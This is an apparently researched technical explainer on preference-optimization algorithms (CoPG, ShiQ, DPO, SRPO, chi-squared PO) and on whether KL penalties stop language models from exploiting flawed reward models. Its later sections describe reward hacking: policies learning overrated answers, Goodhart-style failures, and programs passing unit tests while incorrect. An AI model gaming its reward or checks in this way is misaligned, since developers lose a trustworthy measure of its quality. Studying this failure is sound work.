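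Several older methods are special cases of CoPG. If both answers are fresh samples from the current policy, CoPG's average gradient is twice the ordinary policy gradient. The gradient for a single pair then equals that of Reinforce Leave-One-Out (RLOO) with two samples, which uses the rewards of the other samples as the baseline for each sample. Setting the rewards to 1/4 for the better answer and −1/4 for the worse one gives IPO, up to a constant factor. The connection with RLOO is the most useful because it lets developers apply a familiar update to old data without importance weights.

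### CoPG against DPO and IPO on Llama 2

For the main experiment, Flet-Berliac and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on human-written summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries. The reward model matched 72.8% of the comparisons in the validation set. They then relabeled the training pairs so that the summary with the higher score was always marked as preferred, and trained DPO and IPO on these labels and CoPG on the scores themselves.

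Geist and his coauthors tried six values of β for each method. CoPG did best at 0.06, DPO at 0.1 and IPO at 0.01. When β was too low, the reward of CoPG and DPO dropped during training. CoPG's validation loss did not reveal this drop, so they could detect it only by generating summaries and scoring them. In a rerun at the best settings with 1,024 validation prompts, CoPG consistently reached the highest reward, followed by IPO and then DPO. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues, CoPG also reached a higher reward than the other two at a given KL divergence, while DPO tended to drift furthest from the reference model.

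The summaries were scored with the same model whose scores CoPG had been trained to maximize. Flet-Berliac and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the score as ground truth for the experiment. The result is therefore good evidence that CoPG optimizes a given score well, but it provides little evidence about whether people would prefer the summaries.

The comparison also disadvantages DPO more than the paper suggests, because the reward model's labels do not follow the Bradley-Terry model that DPO assumes. Flet-Berliac and colleagues reason that the labels do follow it, so DPO should eventually maximize the reward. They attribute its poor result to seeing too few rankings of each pair, but more rankings would add nothing, since a fixed reward model ranks a pair the same way every time. Clavier and colleagues later gave DPO the same kind of label in a bandit test and correctly attributed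 its biased solution to the mismatch with Bradley-Terry.

A fairer test would train DPO on the probability σ(R(y) − R(y′)) instead of a hard label. DPO would then have the same optimum as CoPG, and any remaining difference would come from the shape of the loss. Neither team ran this test. The experiment does support the practical point that turning existing scores into hard labels wastes information.

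Some developers still convert scores into preference pairs for DPO. In *OffSeeker* (2026), which covers training research agents without costly online interaction, an evaluator model scored several attempts at each task. The developers paired the two best attempts with the two worst and trained with DPO on the resulting set of about 21,000 pairs. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead used CoPG, partly because it could work directly with an AI judge's ratings.

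### How ShiQ turns logits into values

CoPG needs two answers to the same prompt and uses only the total reward of each, while ShiQ ("Shifted-Q") needs one answer and can use rewards for individual tokens. ShiQ adapts Q-learning, in which a system learns the value q(s,a) of each action, to the logits of a language model. Logits are the raw numbers that a softmax function turns into token probabilities.

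The regularized Bellman equation sets q to the immediate reward plus the smoothed maximum over what follows. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref exp(q/β), so if the logits were trained to equal q, generating text would require running the reference model alongside the new one. Clavier and colleagues avoid this by learning g = q/β + ln π_ref instead, because the softmax of g is the optimal policy.

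This creates a difficulty at the start of training. If all rewards are zero, the reference model is already optimal and nothing should change. Yet its logits generally don't satisfy the equation for g. Adding the same number to every logit in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the equation requires one particular level. Training would therefore change a perfectly good model just to correct these levels. The solution is to write the equation in terms of differences from the reference. With ℓ for the model's logits and v_ℓ(s) = ln Σ_a exp ℓ(s,a), it becomes

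β(ℓ(s,a) − ℓ_ref(s,a)) = r(s,a) + β(v_ℓ(s′) − v_ref(s′)).

When the reward is zero, the reference logits now satisfy the equation exactly. The change is a form of reward shaping, an established technique that alters rewards but not the optimal policy.

The last step deals with delayed rewards. The one-step equation passes information back by roughly one token per update, so a score at the end of a 100-token answer takes about 100 updates to reach the first token. Adding up the equations from position t to the end makes the intermediate values cancel:

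β(v_ℓ(s_t) − v_ref(s_t)) = Σ_{k≥t} [r_k − β ln(π_ℓ(a_k|s_k)/π_ref(a_k|s_k))].

ShiQ minimizes the squared difference between the two sides of a Bellman equation at every position in an answer. The equation holds for any answer, regardless of who or what wrote it, so the method needs no importance weights.

In the example with three answers written as tokens, the optimal policy follows the first token A with C with probability 0.953 and D with probability 0.047, while the reference gives each 0.5. The right-hand side of the equation is 2.5 − 0.5 ln(0.953/0.5) for C and 1 − 0.5 ln(0.047/0.5) for D. Both equal 2.18, the smoothed maximum after A. At the start of the answer, the same calculation gives β ln Z, or 2.13, for every path. CoPG removes this unknown constant by comparing two answers, whereas ShiQ stores it in the overall level of the logits. An earlier method, direct reward optimization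 (DRO), trained a second network to estimate it, which takes much more memory.

Other researchers had already treated logits as values. According to Clavier and colleagues, Han Guo and colleagues did so in 2022 with a similar multi-step equation, but without a penalty for moving away from a reference model. B-Coder, a 2024 method for writing programs, addressed the initialization problem by adding and pretraining a value network. Clavier and colleagues also mention a 2025 algorithm by Yunhao Tang and colleagues that generalizes both DRO and CoPG.

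### Where ShiQ does better

ShiQ's clearest win came in a 5 × 5 grid world. In one version, an agent crossing the grid earns 4 points at an intermediate square and 3 at the goal, and only ShiQ consistently learned to collect both. But Clavier and colleagues say that DPO and CoPG relied only on trajectories with terminal rewards, so neither learned from the intermediate reward. CoPG can use a trajectory's total reward, which would distinguish a path worth 7 points from one worth 3. The test therefore shows the benefit of having the intermediate reward more than the benefit of the algorithm.

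With one score per answer, ShiQ and CoPG performed about equally. Clavier and colleagues trained Cohere's 7-billion-parameter R7B model on the HH dialogues and on UltraFeedback, a collection of scored answers. On HH, where the scores came from a reward model as in the CoPG paper, ShiQ and CoPG reached similar rewards at similar KL divergences, and DPO and DRO gained less. On UltraFeedback, DPO matched their reward but moved much further from the reference model. The theory predicts the tie between ShiQ and CoPG because both methods have the same optimum. ShiQ still has an advantage when developers have only one scored answer per prompt.

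The team also removed parts of ShiQ to see which mattered. It performed worse without the corrected starting point and failed to pass the reward back properly without the multi-step equation. A simpler version that applies the equation only at the start of the answer did as well as full ShiQ.

ShiQ beat both CoPG and a multi-turn version of DPO on BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model calls software functions over several turns. The other methods learned from the total reward of each conversation, while ShiQ was also given information about which turn earned the reward. This result is the most relevant to Geist's view of text generation as a sequence of decisions. The reward comes from checking whether the function calls had the right outcome, so the usual concern about using a learned score applies much less here.

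The evidence is limited, however, because the dataset had only 200 examples, with 40 set aside for testing. At that test size, a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about eight percentage points. The simpler version, applied at the start of each turn, again did as well as full ShiQ. The gain therefore seems to come from assigning credit to turns, and the experiments have not yet shown a benefit from assigning it to individual tokens in a language model.

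### When only comparisons exist

DPO is easiest to justify when developers have only human comparisons. CoPG and ShiQ would first need a reward model trained on those same comparisons, which requires extra computation and introduces errors without adding new human judgments. The reward model can help by scoring new answers, but the experiments above don't test whether this improves quality, because they use the reward model for the final evaluation. Human labels also vary from person to person, so they may be closer to the noisy labels DPO assumes than a reward model's rankings are.

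Even when a reward model is available, using it only to label a dataset before training can be safer. *CroCo* (2026) compares two ways of running DPO on EuroLLM-9B, a European language model. With a fixed dataset labeled in advance, the average score on Danish tasks rose by about 0.6 over the baseline. With a reward model labeling new answers during training, it stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. *CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy learns to exploit the reward model's biases. The result covers one model and one set of tasks, and both setups use DPO, so it doesn't show that DPO would beat CoPG on a fixed dataset.

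Geist has also worked on direct preference methods. Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*, address the fact that the solutions of existing methods depend on which answers happen to be in the comparison data. Their method, SRPO, trains one policy to write answers and another to improve an answer it is shown. The improver tries to produce something people prefer to the original, while the writer tries to leave as little room for improvement as possible. Both have KL penalties. For a given first answer y, the best improver has the familiar form

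π†(y′|y) ∝ π_ref(y′|y) exp(P(y′ ≻ y)/β),

and this lets Choi and colleagues turn the contest into a squared loss on ordinary comparison data, with no Bradley-Terry assumption.

SRPO was tested on summarizing news from a dataset it had not trained on. After five rounds of revision, its summaries beat human-written ones 90% of the time according to an AI judge, 15 points more than DPO's. Five revisions take a lot of extra computation, so the fairer comparison is on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, where SRPO led DPO and IPO by 4 points without any revision.

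### What Cohere used in Command A

*Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a 111-billion-parameter model, lists Geist among its many authors and describes how the company used these methods together. Cohere trained separate expert models for different skills, averaged their weights, and then refined the merged model.

| Part of training | Method | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | SRPO | Comparisons |
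| Tool use | CoPG | Annotators' majority preferences |
| Languages other than English | DPO | Human and synthetic comparisons |
| Code | CoPG | Unit tests and comparisons |
| Math and reasoning | CoPG | Comparisons, some based on correctness |
| Safety | IPO | Comparisons |
| Final polishing | SRPO alternating with CoPG | Reward-model rankings and scores |

For instruction following, Cohere tried DPO, IPO and an older method called SLiC before choosing SRPO, which did best across its evaluations. For safety, DPO and IPO performed about equally. Cohere's choices only partly match the division between scores and comparisons, since it also used CoPG on preference data. Several inventors of CoPG and SRPO worked on Command A, so Cohere's use of these methods is not independent evidence that they are better. It does show that they work at a large scale, although for the code expert Cohere added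 ordinary supervised training and averaged the result with the earlier model to keep CoPG stable.

In the SRPO part of the polishing stage, Cohere also averaged log-likelihoods over the tokens of each answer, following *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, a 2024 paper by Nathan Grinsztajn, Geist and others. Long answers tend to have larger log ratios than short ones, and dividing by length corrects for this. It also makes the effective β smaller for longer answers, so the simple identity between reward gaps and log-ratio gaps no longer holds when two answers differ in length.

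In the CoPG part of polishing, Cohere sampled two new answers per prompt from the current model. CoPG is then the same as two-sample RLOO, so this final step did not use CoPG's ability to learn from old data. Cohere did use that ability for the code expert, which it trained entirely on stored answers.

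## Does the KL penalty stop a model from exploiting a flawed reward?

The KL penalty limits how far a model can exploit errors in its reward, but it does not correct them. A reward model only approximates human judgment, and long training against it often leads to reward over-optimization, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the quality developers care about stalls or falls. Lambert lists typical symptoms, such as repeated text, switches between languages, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer.

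### How the penalty treats an overrated answer

The reward model is trained on people's comparisons of answers, which usually come from the reference model or a similar one, so it is most reliable on text of that kind. The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the reference so that it continues to produce such text. If the policy drifts away, it produces text unlike anything in the comparisons, and a very high score for that text may be a mistake.

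The closed-form solution shows that this protection is limited. If the reward model overrates an answer by e points, the error multiplies the answer's probability under π* by exp(e/β) before normalization. For an error of one point, this factor is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Suppose that one in a thousand of the reference model's answers has a flaw that makes the reward model overrate it by one point, and that all the answers are otherwise equally good. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives flawed answers 0.7% of the time. At β = 0.1, it gives them 96% of the time. If the reference gives flawed answers with a small total probability p, they make up half of the policy's output once the reward error e reaches about β ln(1/p). The penalty therefore works well against small errors and tricks the reference almost never produces, but badly against large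 errors in answers the reference already gives now and then.

Raising β does not fully solve the problem, because the formula treats a genuine one-point advantage the same as a one-point error. The KL divergence does not measure the reward model's uncertainty about a given response.

Geist's teams acknowledge this limit. Flet-Berliac and colleagues write that the penalty is partly meant to avoid reward hacking, but that CoPG has "no additional mechanism for preventing optimizing bad areas of the reward model". Clavier and colleagues say much the same of ShiQ and add that it assumes a reliable reward model, "a condition rarely met in practice".

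### Human ratings of a summarizer with an imperfect reward

In the summarization experiment by Roit and colleagues, the reward came from a classifier that measured only whether the article supports the summary, not whether the summary is informative. A model could therefore score well by writing something short and vague. The KL penalty was supposed to preserve the other qualities of a good summary.

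The team asked people to rate summaries of 100 articles, with three raters for each summary:

| Measure | Before RL | Strong penalty (α = 0.2) | Weak penalty (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accepts the summary | 64% | 83% | 95% |
| Raters find it supported by the article | 27% | 39% | 57% |
| Raters find that it covers the important points | 62% | 71% | 78% |
| Raters find it concise | 35% | 45% | 61% |

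The weak penalty gave better results on every measure in the table, including qualities that the reward did not cover. Its summaries shared fewer words with the human-written ones, but raters found only 24% of the human-written summaries fully supported by the article, so the lower overlap was not a sign of damage. The two models also differed in sampling temperature, but a separate test that varied both settings confirmed that a weaker penalty raises the classifier's acceptance rate and shortens the summaries. In this experiment, the reward was good enough that optimizing more against it still helped.

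But the classifier still missed some errors. A majority of raters found 39 of the weakly penalized model's 100 summaries unsupported. Of these, 28 added a small detail, usually a name, number, place or job title, and the classifier accepted most of them. A KL penalty can't remove such errors, because the reference model makes them too.

The penalty also failed for the smallest model, which had 220 million parameters and learned to write summaries half as long as the human-written ones. With the same settings, including the strong penalty, summaries from the 770-million- and 11-billion-parameter models changed only slightly in length. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger reference model is better at recognizing uninformative summaries and gives them a lower probability. If so, how well the penalty works depends on the quality of the reference model as well as on β.

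### Does the penalty do more than early stopping?

Measuring over-optimization directly requires knowing the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around this by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judges. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the true reward under reinforcement learning followed the curve

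R(d) = d(a − b ln d),

where a and b are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a is twice b, the true reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 7, and if a is three times b, at about 55. There is therefore no universal safe distance. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so a policy could move further before its true reward fell.

Gao and colleagues trained policies with several penalty weights. At a given KL divergence, a penalty raised the measured reward but did not measurably improve the true reward. It affected the true reward much as stopping training early would.

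One would expect the first half of this result from the closed form, since π* has the highest measured reward of any policy at its distance from the reference. The formula gives no reason for the true reward to be higher as well. A penalty still has a practical advantage over early stopping, because training can settle at a limited distance from the reference without anyone choosing when to stop. But choosing β requires some independent measure of quality.

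The finding comes from one size of policy and one size of reward model, and Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to training settings. The runs without an explicit penalty were still restrained, because PPO's limit on each update also slows the drift from the initial policy. They do not know why this indirect restraint seems to cause less over-optimization than the explicit penalty.

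The best distance also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain over a reference policy with no knowledge of the rewards is at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

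where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The product pM is roughly the number of comparisons that bear on one prompt.

If pM is 300, the data term is 6.4, and increasing the KL divergence beyond that value cannot raise the bound. With ten times as much data, the limit rises only to 8.7 and the largest possible gain grows by about 17%. A developer who collects more comparisons can therefore relax the penalty only slowly. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. Because the bound levels off instead of falling, it shows when further drift stops being useful but not how much harm it does.

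Direct preference methods, which train without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve from Gao and colleagues also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. These methods still infer a reward from a limited set of comparisons, and the policy can exploit errors in that implicit reward.

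### Rare answers with enormous errors

A policy can also have a very large reward error despite a small KL divergence from the reference policy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the measured reward as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that if the reference policy's measured reward is heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average measured reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If true quality is light-tailed, so that the extreme scores come from errors, that policy is essentially no better than the reference.

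For example, suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t². Under the reference, it exceeds a million once in a trillion answers. A policy that produces such answers once in 100,000 gains at least 10 points on average, yet its KL divergence is only about 0.00015. The closed form breaks down here as well. The normalizing sum Z averages exp(R/β), and for a heavy-tailed reward that average is infinite at every β. The objective then has no maximum. (A real language model has a finite set of possible answers, so Z is finite, but a few extreme scores could still dominate it.)

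Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see whether real ones behave like this. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the scores from Starling 7B-alpha looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would result in a KL divergence of about 13, for a gain of about 0.02 points. Catastrophic failure of this kind therefore does not seem to be an immediate danger for these models, though future sources of reward could have heavier tails.

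If the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the error is independent in practice, and the results of Gao and colleagues support this doubt. In their experiments, true quality eventually fell, whereas with independent, normally distributed error it would have kept rising along with the measured reward.

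A bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, and a different penalty can too. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes using the Rényi divergence as the penalty, which reweights answers by a power of their reward instead of an exponential. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting this divergence also limits the gain in measured reward.

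### The chi-squared alternative

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak even when rewards are bounded. They add a chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of the probability ratio between the policy and the reference. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, that ratio can reach roughly exp(R_max/β) with the KL penalty alone, but only about 1 + R_max/β with the combined penalty.

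In the example with one flawed answer in a thousand and an error of one point, flawed answers rise to 0.9% of the output under the combined penalty at β = 0.1, compared with 96% under the KL penalty alone. But the combined penalty would limit a rare answer that really was one point better just as much.

Huang and colleagues base this caution on what the data can support. The chi-squared divergence measures how well comparisons of the reference model's answers cover the answers a new policy would give. With the right β, their method, χPO, is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well, whereas DPO's guarantees require the data to cover every policy it might choose. χPO changes DPO only slightly, replacing the log ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm and clipping extreme values. However, the error bound grows exponentially with R_max, and Huang and colleagues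 say it is unclear how to find the best β from data.

This is consistent with the 2019 theory, which allows any strongly convex regularizer. When the reference is uniform, the chi-squared divergence equals that paper's negative Tsallis entropy, up to scale and a constant. That is why a pure chi-squared penalty can also give poor answers a probability of exactly zero. Huang and colleagues keep the KL term to prevent this, because DPO's derivation requires every probability to be positive.

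### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same objective differently. They treat the reference policy as a prior, the belief held before seeing evidence, and exp(R/β) as the evidence. Multiplying the two and normalizing gives the posterior, the updated belief, which is π*. Maximizing J(π) is the same as minimizing π's KL divergence from this posterior, so the two views are mathematically equivalent.

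They disagree about what the penalty is for. Korbak and colleagues point out that plain reward maximization would make a model give only its highest-scoring answer, which would be undesirable even with a perfect reward because a language model should keep its variety. They conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. Their objection is strong against unregularized reinforcement learning but much weaker against Geist's version, which includes the regularizer in the definition of the problem.

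The Bayesian reading helps separate two kinds of failure. Developers may define the wrong target distribution, or training may fail to reach the right one. A flawed reward defines the wrong target, so better optimization only brings the policy closer to it. The Bayesian reading also shows the danger of repeatedly resetting the reference policy, since each reset counts the same evidence again.

The KL-regularized view is less useful for predicting what happens during training. Korbak and colleagues admit that it does not explain why reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and that it gives little guidance on settings such as β. Developers also often stop training before the policy reaches π*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the formal result probably does not hold for early stopping, and cites Gao and colleagues' finding that explicit KL penalties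 add little to early stopping.

### The penalty in 2025 and 2026

The main argument for staying near the reference is much weaker for reasoning models, because a program that compares the final answer with a known solution does not become less accurate when the model's writing changes. This helps explain why many developers of these models have dropped the penalty. Training for long reasoning is also meant to change the model a lot, and computing the penalty requires running a second model. However, some automatic checks also have loopholes. For example, an incorrect program can pass some unit tests, and the argument about overrated answers then applies again.

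*A Comedy of Estimators* (December 2025), a study of KL penalties in this kind of training, supports the decision to drop the penalty in ordinary mathematical training. In its experiments with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on mathematics problems, larger values of β generally led to worse results.

The study also found that common implementations of the penalty do not optimize the intended objective. They estimate the KL divergence from sampled answers, usually with one of two formulas. K1 is the log ratio ln(π/π_ref) for each token. K3 is r − 1 − ln r, where r = π_ref/π, and it varies less from sample to sample. Both give the correct KL divergence on average, but that does not guarantee a correct gradient.

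When the policy changes, the average penalty changes because both the penalty on each answer and the chance of sampling that answer change. Adding the estimate to the loss normally captures only the change in each answer's penalty, while subtracting it from the reward captures only the change in sampling. For K1, the change in each answer's penalty averages to zero, so subtracting K1 from the reward gives the whole gradient.

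| Estimate and placement | Average gradient | Training on fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero, so it adds only noise | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable, but weaker results |

GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, uses K3 in the loss. At the level of single tokens, K3's gradient is that of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref‖π), which may explain why training stays stable. K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss on every task tested. At β = 0.05, the average relative improvement for Qwen was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain, compared with about 16% and 4% for Llama.

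Putting the K1 estimator in the reward gives the regularized reward R − β ln(π/π_ref) that Geist and his co-authors use, and Roit and colleagues implemented it this way in 2023. Some disappointing results with KL penalties may therefore come from how the penalty was implemented. That can't be the whole explanation, because a larger β also hurt performance with the correct gradient. These experiments also don't test how well the penalty protects against a flawed reward, because the rewards came from checking answers against known solutions.

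The penalty is also useful in asynchronous training, where the model learns from answers that older versions of it generated. This saves time but can make training unstable. In tests with a large delay between generating answers and learning from them, a very light penalty (β = 0.005) prevented the instability, as long as the program used K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss.

Staying near the reference can also preserve what a model already knows. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that the loss of earlier abilities correlated strongly (R² = 0.96) with the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task. They also found that reinforcement learning on fresh samples tends to settle on solutions close to the original model. A developer who drops the penalty because the reward is reliable still has reason to measure the KL divergence.
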